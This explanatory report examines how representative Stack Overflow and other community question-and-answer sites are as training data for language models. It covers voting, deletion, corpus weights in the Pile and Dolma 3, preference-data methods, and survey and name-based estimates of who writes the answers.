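# How representative community question-and-answer sites are as training data for language models, and what skews their content

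## How the sites work and what "representative" means

On a community question-and-answer site, members of the public post questions, and other members answer, vote on and edit them. The best known for programmers is Stack Overflow, which Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky opened in September 2008. It is the flagship of Stack Exchange, a network of similar sites on subjects from mathematics to Buddhism. Amendola, Rulli and colleagues (2026) report in *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* that Stack Overflow has over 24 million questions, 36 million answers and 26 million users. Quora, the Chinese site Zhihu and the help forums on Reddit also have large amounts of similar writing.

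Volunteers wrote the content of these sites to help one another, and it is now also used to train language models. In an October 2026 statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), Stack Overflow's senior vice president of community wrote that the site's content helps to train and improve models. Whom and what that content represents depends a good deal on how its pages are produced.

### One thread, taken apart

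A thread is one question with its answers, comments, votes and tags. In an invented example from 2012, a programmer wants to turn the text "5 March 2012" into a date in Python. They write a title and a body with the failing code, then pick tags from a predefined list so that people who know the subject can find the question. Ten minutes later, somebody replies with a few lines that cut the text apart by hand. The code works, and the asker marks the reply as the accepted answer, meaning the one that solved the problem. Two years later, another member posts a tidier solution that uses a function from Python's standard library. Readers vote on both answers, and the accepted one now has 11 net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) while the later one has 13. People also comment to ask for details or point out mistakes, and other members edit the wording.

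Acceptance and votes therefore reflect different judgements, since one person accepts an answer, usually early and in a hurry, while many passers-by vote over years. Stack Overflow recognises the most striking disagreements with a badge called Populist, which a member earns when their answer gets more than double the score of an accepted answer that has more than 10. Stack Overflow (2026) reported that 21 members earned it that February. Many questions never get an accepted answer. *Technical Q&A Site Answer Recommendation via Question Boosting* (2022) counted 1,236,748 questions about Python, of which 674,360 (55%) were resolved, 386,529 had answers but no resolution, and 175,859 had no answer.

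Votes also determine what members can do on the site. A member gains 10 points of reputation, a public score, for each upvote on a question or answer, up to 200 points a day. Members with enough reputation can edit other people's posts without review and vote to close questions. Stack Overflow (2026) said in February that it had widened access to voting and commenting over the previous year, so a vote from 2026 may come from someone who could not have cast one in 2012.

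Closing a question stops new answers but leaves the page up. The network's *Guidelines for reviewing Close votes* list reasons such as missing details, several questions in one, and questions that mostly invite opinion. Members also close duplicates. In 2013, Stack Overflow replaced the reasons "not constructive" and "not a real question" with gentler wording, including "primarily opinion based" (*The war of the closes*). For most of the site's life, it was the wrong place to ask which of two tools experienced people preferred, but on 19 February 2026 it opened opinion-based questions to all users as an experiment.

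Closed questions made up less than 4% of the dataset in *Characterization and Prediction of Questions without Accepted Answers on Stack Overflow* (2021), which covered 45 million questions and answers. Deletion removes a post from public view, so this figure includes only closed questions that were not deleted. *On the Feasibility of Predicting Questions being Forgotten in Stack Overflow* (2021), citing earlier work by Correa and colleagues, ranks deleted questions lowest in quality, with closed questions just above them.

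Stack Overflow's founders meant the site to be selective but open to beginners. In *Strange and maddening rules* (2018), on the blog Joel on Software, Spolsky recalled that regulars on the older Usenet newsgroups disliked repeated questions so much that they welcomed only esoteric ones. He and Atwood decided that nothing was too basic for Stack Overflow "as long as you did some homework before asking the question". They accepted that some advanced members would get bored and leave.

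Most researchers get this content from the data dump, a bulk file of all public posts that Stack Exchange releases every quarter. Brent Ozar's *Download the Current Stack Overflow Database for Free (2022-06)* (2022) describes a version with 56 million posts, 85 million comments, 230 million rows of votes and 150 million rows of post history, which records edits. Comments outnumber posts, so a dataset of only questions and answers omits more pieces of writing than it includes, and some of the omitted comments are corrections. The June 2022 dump also contains the great majority of what is on the site today, because the number of new questions has fallen steeply since. Stack Overflow's *Learn more about your site with the SE Data Explorer* (2016) lists voting behaviour among the sensitive items that the searchable public copy omits, so a researcher can see that an answer has 13 votes but not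 who cast them.

### The other sites

The other Stack Exchange sites work the same way but accept different questions. MathOverflow, for instance, takes research mathematics and rejects homework. Sites outside the network also differ in format. In *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) contrast Stack Overflow's structured format, which favours accuracy and brevity over open-ended talk, with Reddit and Zhihu, where nested replies allow extended discussion. Quora and Zhihu take questions on almost anything, including personal experience. Reddit is primarily a discussion site, and its help forums each have their own rules. Yahoo Answers, which Yahoo closed in 2021, covered every subject in a dozen languages and drew ridicule for badly worded questions and wrong answers. Many of these sites use votes to order what people see, and Pang and colleagues warn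 that ranking by popularity can reinforce dominant views while minority ones go unread. Given these differences, a finding about Stack Overflow is weak evidence about Quora and even weaker evidence about Zhihu.

In June 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) opened a trial version of Stack Overflow for Agents, a separate site where AI coding agents search for solutions, draft posts and report whether other agents' fixes worked. People register their agents under their own Stack Overflow accounts, and the site's instructions tell each agent to show its drafts to its human operator before publishing. The company recommends the resulting posts to AI laboratories for training and evaluation. No survey of programmers covers the agents that write these posts.

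### Three ways into a model

The first way a thread can reach a model is through the pretraining corpus, the large body of text from which the model first learns to predict the next word. The thread is included as running text, with the question followed by one or more answers. A model would learn a little Python from the date thread, and a little about how people phrase such questions and how others reply. How much it learns depends partly on the mixture weight, the share of the training text that comes from one source, counting repeats.

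After pretraining, developers usually train the model on examples of instructions with good responses, and question-and-answer threads are already nearly in that form. *LongForm* (2023) took 50 examples from each of 88 subject sites in the Stack Exchange portion of the Pile, a public pretraining corpus, using the question and its details as the instruction and the answer as the output. The equal quotas are in effect a choice about representation, because they give Buddhism as much weight as chemistry, however many people ask about each. Other sets are tiny and hand-picked. *LIMIT* (2023) describes the LIMA training set, which has 1,000 examples from Stack Overflow, Reddit, wikiHow and other sources, including some the compilers wrote themselves. With so few examples, the compilers' taste probably matters more than the make-up of any site.

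The third route into training data is through votes, which can be used to make preference data. This consists of pairs of answers with the better one marked, and it is used to teach a model what people prefer. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes an early way to make it from Stack Exchange. Each answer gets a score of log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted it; an answer with negative votes gets −1. The researchers then sample two answers with different scores and label the higher-scoring one as better.

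In the date thread, the accepted answer has 11 votes, and log₂(12) is about 3.6, which rounds to 4. Acceptance adds 1, for a score of 5. The later answer has 13 votes and scores 4, since log₂(14) is about 3.8. The hand-cut solution is therefore preferred over the library function. If the later answer had 22 to 44 votes, the two would tie and the thread would yield no pair. It would need at least 45 votes for the library function to be preferred.

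The method in *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reverses the label because it ignores acceptance and compares only net votes, so 13 beats 11. The researchers built about 15 million such pairs from Stack Exchange and used them to train a reward model, which is a model that scores answers. Training uses a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the answers' scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the labels as closely as possible, and developers can then train a language model to produce answers that score highly.

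The choice of site also matters. Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites and tested it on RewardBench, which measures whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The model scored 84.4 with Stack Exchange pairs, 77.0 with Reddit pairs and 69.0 with Quora pairs. Reddit votes have still been used as preference data, notably in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. *VPO* (2024) used the vote counts in that dataset to work out how strong each preference was, not just which answer had more votes.

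A developer can use the same threads at several stages of training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) used one ready-made Stack Exchange dataset for the example answers, the reward model's training pairs and the reinforcement learning that followed. If Stack Exchange voters share a blind spot, a model trained this way is exposed to it at every stage.

### Representative of what?

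Whether a dataset is representative depends on the target population, meaning the people, problems or knowledge it should stand for. A skew is a difference between the make-up of the dataset and that of the target. At least three targets are relevant to community question-and-answer sites, and arguments about the sites often shift from one to another.

One group the text could represent is the people who have such problems. This matters most when a model learns manners or preferences from the text, because it learns those of the people who wrote it. The sites represent this group poorly, even before considering age, country or gender. In the data that Amendola and colleagues processed, only 3 million of the 22 million users, or about one in seven, had ever posted an answer. People who never registered wrote none of the answers.

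A site could also be representative of the problems programmers have, but Stack Overflow's rules deliberately work against this. Members close duplicate questions, so a problem that affects a hundred thousand programmers may have a single well-kept thread, as may one that affected only four. This is sensible for a reference library, but it makes the number of threads on a subject a poor guide to how often people run into it.

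Another possible target is answers that are correct and current. The number of people behind an answer hardly matters here, because one right answer from an unrepresentative expert is enough. But nothing on the page certifies that an answer is correct and current. *Characterization and Prediction of Questions without Accepted Answers on Stack Overflow* notes that an accepted answer can go out of date, although askers may withdraw their acceptance, and that an answer nobody accepted can be correct. The study had no feasible way to detect such cases among its 45 million posts.

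An invented example shows how the targets conflict. Suppose that of every 100 programming problems in the world, 60 concern web pages, 30 concern databases and 10 concern the firmware inside medical devices. Firmware engineers are not allowed to post their employers' code, so they never ask in public. A dataset of 100 threads has 80 on web pages, 20 on databases and none on firmware, and some of the answers are out of date.

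| | Web pages | Databases | Firmware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the world | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Threads in the dataset | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| of which outdated | 4 | 10 | 0 | 14 |
| Threads, counting each database thread twice | 80 | 40 | 0 | 120 |
| of which outdated | 4 | 20 | 0 | 24 |

Web problems outnumber database problems two to one in the world but four to one in the dataset. Counting each database thread twice corrects that ratio exactly. It doesn't help with firmware, because the dataset has no firmware threads to count. Firmware is a coverage gap, a part of the target population that is missing from the dataset, and only new text can fill it. Double counting also makes the dataset worse on the third target. Outdated answers rise from 14% to 20% of the total, because the database threads happened to be the more outdated ones. The reweighting also doesn't change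 who wrote the answers.

A narrow source may also do well on a target that seems to need a broad one. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model only on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics site. It scored 83.3 on RewardBench, barely below the 84.4 for the whole network, although the test covers chat, safety and reasoning. A mathematics forum is a poor sample of people's problems, but by the standards of that test, it was nearly as good as the full network for training a model to judge which of two answers is better. It is less clear whether its voters' tastes match anyone else's on questions without a right answer, since more pairs brought no steady improvement on tests of subjective preference in the larger training run.

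### From author to reader

A skew in the training text does not always appear in the trained model's output. When it does, this is called carry-over, and many things can prevent it. For example, hand-written date code can enter the training text because an answerer knew one way to do the job and the asker accepted the first reply that worked. The site's rules help keep that code in place, since the accepted mark stays unless the asker moves it, and members who close later duplicates send newcomers to the old thread. An edit could still fix the code.

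The people who compile the dataset then choose which answers to keep. Keeping only accepted answers preserves the hand-written code and drops the library function, while keeping only the highest-voted answer does the reverse. In pretraining, the thread is mixed with manuals, tutorials and other people's code, much of which uses the library function. Later training can shift the model toward either answer, and the two methods of building preference data do so in opposite directions for this thread. The model's output also depends on how the user asks and whether the model can look up the documentation before it replies. The same skew might disappear at one of these stages and grow at another.

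Evidence tends to cover one link at a time. Surveys and profile data describe the people who post, and studies of rewards help explain why they write what they do. Content checks examine the text after the site's rules have been applied. Training-set records show what the dataset compilers kept and how heavily they weighted it. Experiments that change only the training text can show that the text caused a difference in the model. Tests of finished models come closest to what users see, but it is hard to identify causes from them, because an outdated or lopsided answer might come from Stack Overflow, another source in the corpus, or the people who later rated the model's replies.

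## Training-set records: how much of this text is used

People who compile open training sets often publish a list of their sources, the size of each, and the rules for what they kept. These lists are the most direct evidence that question-and-answer text went into a model. Older lists tend to name the sites, while several recent ones give only broad categories such as "web" and "code".

### The Pile

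The research group EleutherAI released the Pile dataset at the end of 2020. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) lists 22 components totaling 825.18 GiB (a GiB is about 1.07 billion bytes). Stack Exchange makes up 32.20 GiB of this, or 3.9%.

The compilers also decided how many times a model would go through each component, giving more passes to sources they considered better. Stack Exchange got two passes, the general web crawl got one and English Wikipedia got three. Counting repeats, the corpus comes to 1,254.20 GiB, of which Stack Exchange is 64.39 GiB:

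64.39 / 1,254.20 = 5.13%

Repeating Stack Exchange twice increases its share of the Pile by a factor of about 1.3, because most of the other components repeat as well. The average byte appears 1.52 times, and 2/1.52 is about 1.3. Stack Exchange has more than three times the weight of English Wikipedia, which makes up 1.53% after three passes.

These are shares of bytes, but a model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Gao and colleagues found that Stack Exchange had among the fewest bytes per token of the Pile's components, along with GitHub code and mathematical text, so its share of the tokens is somewhat higher than 5.13%. Measuring in bytes also makes the Pile hard to compare with newer corpora, whose compilers usually count in tokens.

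According to an appendix, the compilers kept only the top three answers to each question, and only those with at least three upvotes. This left 15,622,475 documents, mostly from Stack Overflow. They come from 365 sites, including "meta" sites, where members discuss how to run the main ones. The documents average 2.16 KiB, or roughly 2,200 characters.

The compilers put "Q:" before each question and "A:" before each answer, and left out all other information about the post. Both answers in the date thread from the previous section qualify, because each has well over three upvotes. The resulting text doesn't show which answer the asker accepted, how many votes each received or that one is two years newer.

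The vote threshold removes many bad answers, but it also favours popular subjects. An answer about Python dates can collect three upvotes in an afternoon, while a correct answer about an unusual barcode scanner may have only two after ten years because hardly anyone has that scanner.

### Later open corpora

Some later compilers kept more of each thread. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) describes a dataset that includes every answer to each question, with the accepted answer first and the rest sorted by votes. It also includes comments, which users of the dataset can remove. The compilers included the meta sites because they found them more conversational. In this format, the hand-written code would come first among the answers in the date thread, despite its lower vote count, and any comment pointing out a mistake in it would stay in the text.

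*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) also keeps the answers in the order in which the site shows them. The corpus contains about 8 terabytes of openly licensed text from 30 sources. Its online forums category, which includes Stack Exchange, GitHub discussions and chat logs from users of the Ubuntu operating system, totals 165 GB, or about 2% of the raw text. Stack Exchange's share must be smaller than that and well below its share of the Pile, mainly because the corpus is so much larger, with 4,775 GB of source code alone.

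Developers can also save question-and-answer text for midtraining, a shorter stage after the main pretraining run with a smaller and more carefully chosen mix of data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI midtrained OLMo 2, its family of open models. The developers included their Stack Exchange data twice in a mix of 100 billion tokens and four times in one of 300 billion, to keep each source's share roughly constant. The larger mix therefore contains more Stack Exchange text but no additional threads or authors.

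The pretraining corpus for the next generation of these models, Dolma 3 Mix, has no Stack Exchange entry. *Olmo 3* (2025) breaks it down into 76.1% web pages from Common Crawl (a public archive of the web), 13.6% scientific PDFs, 6.89% code from GitHub and smaller amounts of mathematics, research papers and Wikipedia. The developers saved data in question-and-answer form for midtraining, partly because there is usually too little of it to matter among trillions of tokens.

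The midtraining mix does include a forum source, "Reddit To Flashcards", which makes up 5.9% of the mix. The developers picked Reddit forums on academic subjects and had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, rewrite posts and their comments as multiple-choice questions. Reddit's members still determine which subjects come up, but the model produced most of the wording.

Forum text also influenced which web pages went into the main corpus. The developers trained a classifier to score pages for quality, and its examples of good text included ELI5, a dataset of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The other good examples were mostly conversations with AI models. The developers then removed low-scoring pages and repeated high-scoring ones. In one example they give, they drop the bottom 40% of pages and include the top 5% seven times. So a page that resembles a good Reddit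 explanation has a better chance of entering the corpus, whatever site it comes from.

Reports from 2026 vary widely in detail. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) divides 23.8 trillion training tokens into five categories: English web (35.00%), multilingual web (5.00%), code (35.47%), science and technical subjects (23.87%) and other (0.65%). Stack Overflow threads could be in any of them. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) also gives planned shares by language and type of content, but the developers stopped the first stage after 6.4 trillion of about 8 trillion scheduled tokens.

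About 70% of the corpus in *Motif 3* (2026) comes from public datasets that NVIDIA released, so anyone looking for Stack Exchange text would have to search those datasets. The paper's list of sources is also explicitly incomplete. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) documents its data in more detail, giving the raw size, number of passes and final share of every source in each phase of pretraining. It also lists sources that the developers considered but did not use.

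| Corpus | Named question-and-answer text | Size | Share | What the compilers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Stack Exchange | 32.20 GiB before repeats | 5.13% of bytes after repeats | Top three answers with at least three upvotes |
| Common Pile | Stack Exchange, grouped with GitHub discussions and Ubuntu chat | 165 GB for the group | About 2% of raw text for the group | Openly licensed text, with answers in the site's order |
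| Dolma 3, pretraining | None | – | – | Web pages that passed deduplication and quality scoring |
| Dolma 3, midtraining | Reddit To Flashcards | 5.9 billion tokens | 5.9% of tokens | Rewritten posts from academic Reddit forums |
| Beam | None | – | – | Five broad categories of text |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally describe the training data of their leading models in broad terms, such as public web pages and licensed material, and don't publish a mixture weight for each source. Stack Overflow says its content helps to train models but doesn't give amounts either. The figures above are therefore a guide to what open developers do, and applying any of them to the models most people use would be a guess.

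### What drops out along the way

A thread has to get through several rounds of selection before it reaches a model, and the site itself does the first. Suppose a programmer asks on Stack Overflow why a certain barcode scanner drops every tenth digit. After a year, the question has no answers, no votes, one comment and 200 views.

The network's deletion rules, which members maintain on Meta Stack Exchange, include an automatic clean-up that, by default, removes unanswered questions after 365 days if they have a score of zero, fewer than two comments and an average of fewer than 1.5 views a day. The scanner question averages about 0.5 views a day, so the rule removes it. Although no answer is lost, the site no longer has evidence that somebody had this problem. Because the rule doesn't apply to popular questions, it makes the surviving threads less representative of the problems programmers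 have.

Deleted posts stay on the company's servers, where moderators and experienced members can still see them, but they do not appear in the data dump. Deleting a question also removes all its answers from the dump. Closed questions appear in the dump until they are deleted. In *adventures in delclusionism* (2009), Stack Overflow told members that a vote to close was really a vote for eventual deletion, with duplicates as the main exception. A clean-up rule now deletes many closed questions after nine days if they have no positive score and no accepted or positively scored answer. Under the guidelines, members should downvote wrong answers but leave them up, so the dump contains many answers that readers have already rejected.

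Because the dump omits deleted questions, researchers have to find them indirectly. In *Chaff from the Wheat*, Correa and Sureka (2014) compared 24 successive dumps of Stack Overflow to find questions that appeared in an earlier dump but not in the one from June 2013. After checking web pages to remove errors, they counted 270,604 deleted questions, on average 7.6% of the questions in a month. The true figure is higher, since a question posted and deleted between two dumps appears in neither.

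About 80% of these deleted questions had a score of zero, and only 5–6% had a positive one. Common tags included homework, job-hunting and polls. But some questions were very popular, with one reaching a score of 695 and one receiving 637 answers. The average deleted question had 2.96 answers, compared with 1.84 for the site as a whole, although the median was only 1. At that average, deleting the questions also removed about 800,000 answers. The deletions thus removed a good deal of popular but off-topic discussion as well as bad questions, which probably left the dump more technical and less chatty than what people posted.

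It is less clear who deleted the questions. Correa and Sureka attribute 88% of the deletions to moderators and 12% to the askers, based on the notice on each deleted question. According to Meta Stack Exchange, however, the moderation notice covers every deletion not made by the author, including votes by ordinary members and automatic clean-ups. If the notice worked the same way in 2013, the 88% includes those deletions too.

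Deletion rates also vary by period and subject. Motherboard, summarising a paper in *IEEE Software*, reported that the share of Stack Overflow questions that were deleted or unanswered rose from about 22% in 2011 to nearly 40% in 2014. That figure includes unanswered questions, which can stay in the dump for a year or more. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) found that moderation had removed more than 20% of the ChatGPT-related questions in its sample, probably because of the site's restrictions on using the chatbot. A dataset built from the dump would therefore understate how often programmers asked about ChatGPT.

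Members can also edit posts between dumps, but this seems to change little over a few months, at least on the smaller sites. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, compared two dumps of the network, excluding Stack Overflow, and found that fewer than one answer in 150 changed length between September 2023 and April 2024.

If somebody had answered the scanner question correctly and received two upvotes, the thread would have stayed on the site and entered the dump. The Pile would have excluded the answer for lack of a third vote, but the answer would have been eligible for the Common Pile like any other.

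Deduplication comes next in many corpora. Dolma 3 had 38.7 billion web documents before this step. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. The last step deleted extra copies of any repeated passage of 500 bytes or more. This could damage some question-and-answer threads, because programmers often paste long error messages or standard blocks of code into their posts. If the same passage appears in 40 threads, most of them may keep only the discussion around it.

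Finally, the compilers set the weight of each part of the mix. For Dolma 3, they trained many small models of 30 million parameters on different mixes, tested each on a set of tasks and used the results to predict the best mix. Pages on science and software make up a much larger share of the chosen mix than of the web. Because the weights were chosen to improve test results, they don't measure how many people write about a subject or need help with it.

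### Copies in web crawls

When a corpus lists Stack Exchange as a separate entry, that entry's share is a lower bound on the corpus's Stack Exchange text. The threads are also ordinary web pages that archives such as Common Crawl can contain, and other websites republish them. In the Pile, such copies could also appear in the selection from Common Crawl and in OpenWebText2, which consists of web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted.

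These copies can bypass the compilers' selection rules. A crawled page may include the scanner answer with two upvotes, because the Pile's vote threshold applied only to text from the dump. A crawl from 2013 may also contain a question that the site deleted in 2014.

The size of this hidden share depends on the corpus. In the Pile it is probably small compared with the named share. Gao and colleagues sorted each component's text into topics and found that programming was largely absent from their Common Crawl selection. Dolma 3 has no named share, so any text from these sites is in the hidden share. Its web pages total 4.51 trillion tokens, and the compilers increased the weight of pages on software development. The corpus also includes a separate collection of mathematical web pages, where threads from the mathematics sites would fit.

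Counting pages from stackoverflow.com would not reliably measure the hidden share, because deduplication can remove the original page and keep a copy from another site. When near-identical pages appeared on different websites, Dolma 3's deduplication kept the one crawled most recently. If that was a copy on an advertising site, the corpus lists the thread under that site's address. Searching for the text itself would be more reliable, but it would still miss material that a model has reworded, as in the Reddit flashcards.

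### Words near "he" and "she"

Gao and colleagues also looked for social bias in the Pile's text. For each word, they measured how much more often it appeared in the same sentence as "he" than in the same sentence as "she", and multiplied the difference by the square root of the word's frequency. This keeps very rare words from dominating the list. If two words have the same difference but one is 100 times as common, the more common word scores 10 times as high.

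Among adjectives and adverbs, "military", "criminal" and "offensive" leaned strongly towards "he", while "little", "married", "sexual" and "happy" leaned towards "she". The researchers also averaged the sentiment of the words around each pronoun for each component of the Pile. They found no significant difference between the pronouns overall, but noted that this did not make the text free of gender bias.

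A check like this covers the people a text mentions, so it is a poor guide to who wrote the text. Someone asking for help with code writes "I" and "my function" and may not mention anyone else. If a woman writes that her manager insists on an old version of Python because he distrusts the new one, the sentence counts towards "he". A component with many sentences about men could have mostly female authors, and the reverse is just as possible.

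The method is rough even as a description of the people mentioned. Gao and colleagues ran a similar check for religion and found that "religious" often appeared near "atheist". They attributed this to the kind of conversation in which "atheist" comes up, since "religious" hardly describes atheists. They also left out the pronoun "they" because they would have had to separate its singular and plural uses.

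Nothing else in the Pile's Stack Exchange text identifies the authors either, because the compilers kept only the questions and answers. To learn the authors' country, age or gender, researchers have to check the sites' user profiles or ask the members directly.

These records also don't measure how the text affects a model. A weight of 5.13% means that about one byte in twenty came from Stack Exchange. Those bytes could strongly influence how a model answers a question about Python dates but have almost no effect on how it writes a poem.

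## Surveys and profile data: who writes

Survey respondents report their own age, gender and country, but only some members choose to respond, and many of those who do have never posted. Researchers can instead use the profiles of people who have posted, but Stack Overflow doesn't ask members for their gender, and many leave out their real name or location. Researchers therefore have to guess the missing details, usually with software, and some guesses are wrong.

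### Who answers the survey

Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey* drew over 49,000 responses from 177 countries. The United States accounted for 20.4% of them, Germany for 8.6% and India for 7.2%. About 60% came from the top ten countries, of which only India is outside Europe and North America.

The 2022 edition has more detail about respondents and was the last to include a question about gender. Stack Overflow (2022) counted 73,268 usable responses. About 69% of respondents were under 35, 73% were professional developers and about 70% had a degree. Respondents could choose more than one ethnicity; 39% chose white, 37% European, 10% Indian and 1.5% Black.

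The company recruited people mainly through its own channels, such as messages on the site, its blog, email lists and banner ads. It warned that highly engaged users were therefore more likely to notice the invitation. Because of US sanctions, the survey software blocked traffic from Crimea, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. Some people got around the block, and 723 respondents gave Iran as their country, more than the 632 who gave China, which wasn't blocked.

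Even with this tilt towards engaged users, most respondents rarely post, so the survey describes the site's readers better than the people who write its content. Among those with an account, 23% had never asked, answered, voted or commented, and another 46% did so once a month or less. Only about 13% took part several times a week or more. Of all respondents, including those without accounts, a little over 60% had ever taken part, some only by voting.

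Statisticians often correct a lopsided sample by weighting it, or counting some people's answers more than others'. Women and non-binary people made up 9.8% of Stack Overflow's American respondents in 2022. *Gender Differences in Participation and Reward on Stack Overflow* (May, Wachs and Hannak, 2018) cites a figure of 25% for women's share of American computing jobs in 2015. To match that share, Stack Overflow would have to count each woman or non-binary respondent about 2.6 times and everyone else about 0.8 times.

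Stack Overflow tried this kind of weighting on the American results of one survey, and the mix of jobs changed only slightly, with a few more designers and fewer DevOps specialists (who maintain the systems that release and run software). JetBrains' *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) covers 24,534 developers and weights their answers by region, employment, programming language and use of JetBrains products. The company still warns that its customers may have been more likely to respond. Weighting can only give more influence to the women who responded, and they may like the site more than the women who did not respond.

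### Five per cent women or ten

Published figures for the share of women among Stack Overflow survey respondents differ by about a factor of two. Amendola and colleagues write that the share stayed at about 10% from 2015 to 2022, but *A Large Scale Survey of Motivation in Software Development* (Amit and Feitelson, 2024) gives 5.3% for 2021. The survey results support the lower figure. In 2022, 3,662 of the 70,853 people who answered the gender question, or 5.17%, were women. May and colleagues give 7.6% for 2017, and *Women in the 2016 Stack Overflow Survey* (Silge, 2017) gives 5.76% for 2016.

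The 10% figure probably describes other groups. Silge, a data scientist at Stack Overflow, also cites an estimate by the web-traffic company Quantcast that women were about 10% of the site's readers. Women and non-binary people together made up close to 10% of American respondents in 2022, but only 5.6% of Indian and 4.4% of Polish ones. Studies that guess gender from profiles also tend to produce figures of around 10%. A figure such as "10% of Stack Overflow" is therefore unclear unless it specifies visitors, survey respondents or people who post.

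Other surveys of programmers find similarly few women. Women made up 4.2% of respondents to Amit and Feitelson's survey, which they publicised through emails to GitHub contributors and through social networks, especially Reddit. They took the similarity to Stack Overflow's figure as a sign that their sample represented developers reasonably well. *A Look at Gender Demographics in the Developer Community* reports that 7% of the 39,471 respondents to the 2022 *State of JavaScript* survey of web programmers were women or non-binary. But these surveys all reach people through online programming communities. If women are less likely to spend time in such communities, the surveys will all undercount women and still agree with one another.

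### Guessing gender from names

Amendola and colleagues used profiles instead. Of the 3 million members who had posted an answer, about 1 million gave both a name and a location. A program called genderComputer assigned a gender to 622,995 of them, based on how common each name is among men and women in each country. Location helps with names such as Andrea, which is usually a woman's name in Britain and a man's in Italy. The program can also decode usernames such as "w35l3y" (Wesley).

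It labelled 10.97% of these answerers as women. Their share of the text is smaller, because they wrote less. Among members who had answered questions since 2017, those labelled women had posted 20.18 answers each on average, and those labelled men 29.64. With 11% women, their share of the answers is:

(0.11 × 20.18) / (0.11 × 20.18 + 0.89 × 29.64) = 7.8%

By the same calculation, women cast about 9% of these members' upvotes. That matters for preference data, which depends on who votes as well as who writes.

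To test the program, the researchers paid people to judge 440 usernames. The program had labelled 44 of them female, and the raters agreed on 26. The researchers then checked the other 18 themselves and agreed with the program on nine, which brought the confirmed labels to 35 of 44, or 80%. For names labelled male, the figure was 90%.

These error rates can change the estimate a great deal. Out of every 100 labelled members, 11 are labelled women, and 80% of them, or 8.8, really are women. The other 89 are labelled men. If the wrong 10% of those labels all belong to women, they add another 8.9:

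11 × 0.80 + 89 × 0.10 = 17.7

On these assumptions, women are about 18% of the labelled answerers rather than 11%. The program labelled far more people as men than as women, so a 10% error rate among those labelled as men means it missed about as many women as it found.

But 18% is an upper limit, because it assumes that every name wrongly labelled male belongs to a woman. The published rates imply that the raters disagreed with about 35 of some 352 male labels but judged only about four of those names to be female. They classed the other 31 or so as neither, a category that included names they couldn't agree on. If women hold four in 352 of the male labels, rather than 10%, the estimate falls to about 10%.

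May and colleagues had also checked genderComputer by hand on 100 members it labeled male and 100 it labeled female. They agreed with 97 of the male labels but only 44 of the female ones. At those rates, if the tool labeled 11% of members female, the actual share would be about 7.5%.

| Error rates used | Labelled women who are women | Labelled men who are women | Implied share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
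| Amendola and colleagues, every wrong male label a woman | 80% | 10% | 17.7% |
| Amendola and colleagues, four in 352 | 80% | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| May and colleagues, every wrong male label a woman | 44% | 3% | 7.5% |

An accuracy rate may not carry over to a new sample, partly because it depends on the proportion of women in the sample. Suppose a program that guesses gender from names recognises 90% of women and mistakes 1% of men for women, whatever the sample. In a group of 100 women and 900 men, it labels 90 women and nine men as women, so 91% of its female labels are right. In a group of 20 women and 980 men, it labels 18 women and about 10 men as women, so only about 64% are right.

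The two checks also used different judges and different members. May and colleagues checked only members with at least 100 reputation points. Both checks measured whether a label matched the gender other people would infer from the profile. This suits Amendola and colleagues, who studied how members treat answerers they take to be women. It is less helpful for counting authors, since a woman who posts as "Mark" would be counted as a correctly labelled man.

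About four-fifths of the 3 million answerers have no gender label. Assuming the existing labels are correct, women make up about 6% of all answerers if 5% of the unlabeled group are women, and about 18% if 20% are. Either is possible, because some women choose neutral or male usernames to avoid harassment, and name databases are much less accurate for names from outside Europe.

The study's gender labels cover only 21% of the site's answerers, but those members wrote about 14.2 million of its 36 million answers, or 39%. They averaged about 23 answers each, compared with roughly 9 for everyone else. The other 61% of answers came from people whose gender nobody has estimated.

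### Who asks, who answers and how well

Because the female labels were weak, May and colleagues ran a second program, Gender Guesser, and kept only members on whom both programs agreed. Their manual check then agreed with 84% of the female labels and 96% of the male ones. They compared 10,571 women with the same number of randomly chosen men.

On average, the women had asked more questions than the men (16.4 to 13.5), but the men had posted about twice as many answers (39.8 to 19.5). The men also had far more reputation, averaging 1,703 points to the women's 942. The gap was smaller at the median, where women had 73% of the men's reputation, compared with 55% at the mean. This suggests that a small number of men with very high reputation raised the men's average.

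The researchers analyzed the gap in reputation with the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a method economists use to study wages. It splits a difference between two groups into a part that comes from what their members do and a part that remains when they do the same things. Differences in activity and other measured traits explained 89% of the gap (on a logarithmic scale), and the number of answers was by far the largest factor. The remaining 11% could reflect discrimination, differences the researchers hadn't measured, or both. At the time of the study, an upvote on a question earned half as many points as one on an answer, which put people who mostly asked questions at a disadvantage.

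Amendola and colleagues found a similar pattern in more recent data. Men averaged 1,529 points and women 973. If the women had posted as many answers as the men and earned reputation at the same rate per answer as before, they would have had about 1,429 points:

973 × 29.64 / 20.18 ≈ 1,429

That would close about four-fifths of the gap, though the calculation is rough because people also earn reputation in other ways. Men's answers had a higher average score too, 2.04 compared with 1.69. Keeping only answers above a vote threshold, as the Pile did, could therefore reduce women's share of the training text further, depending on how the scores are spread.

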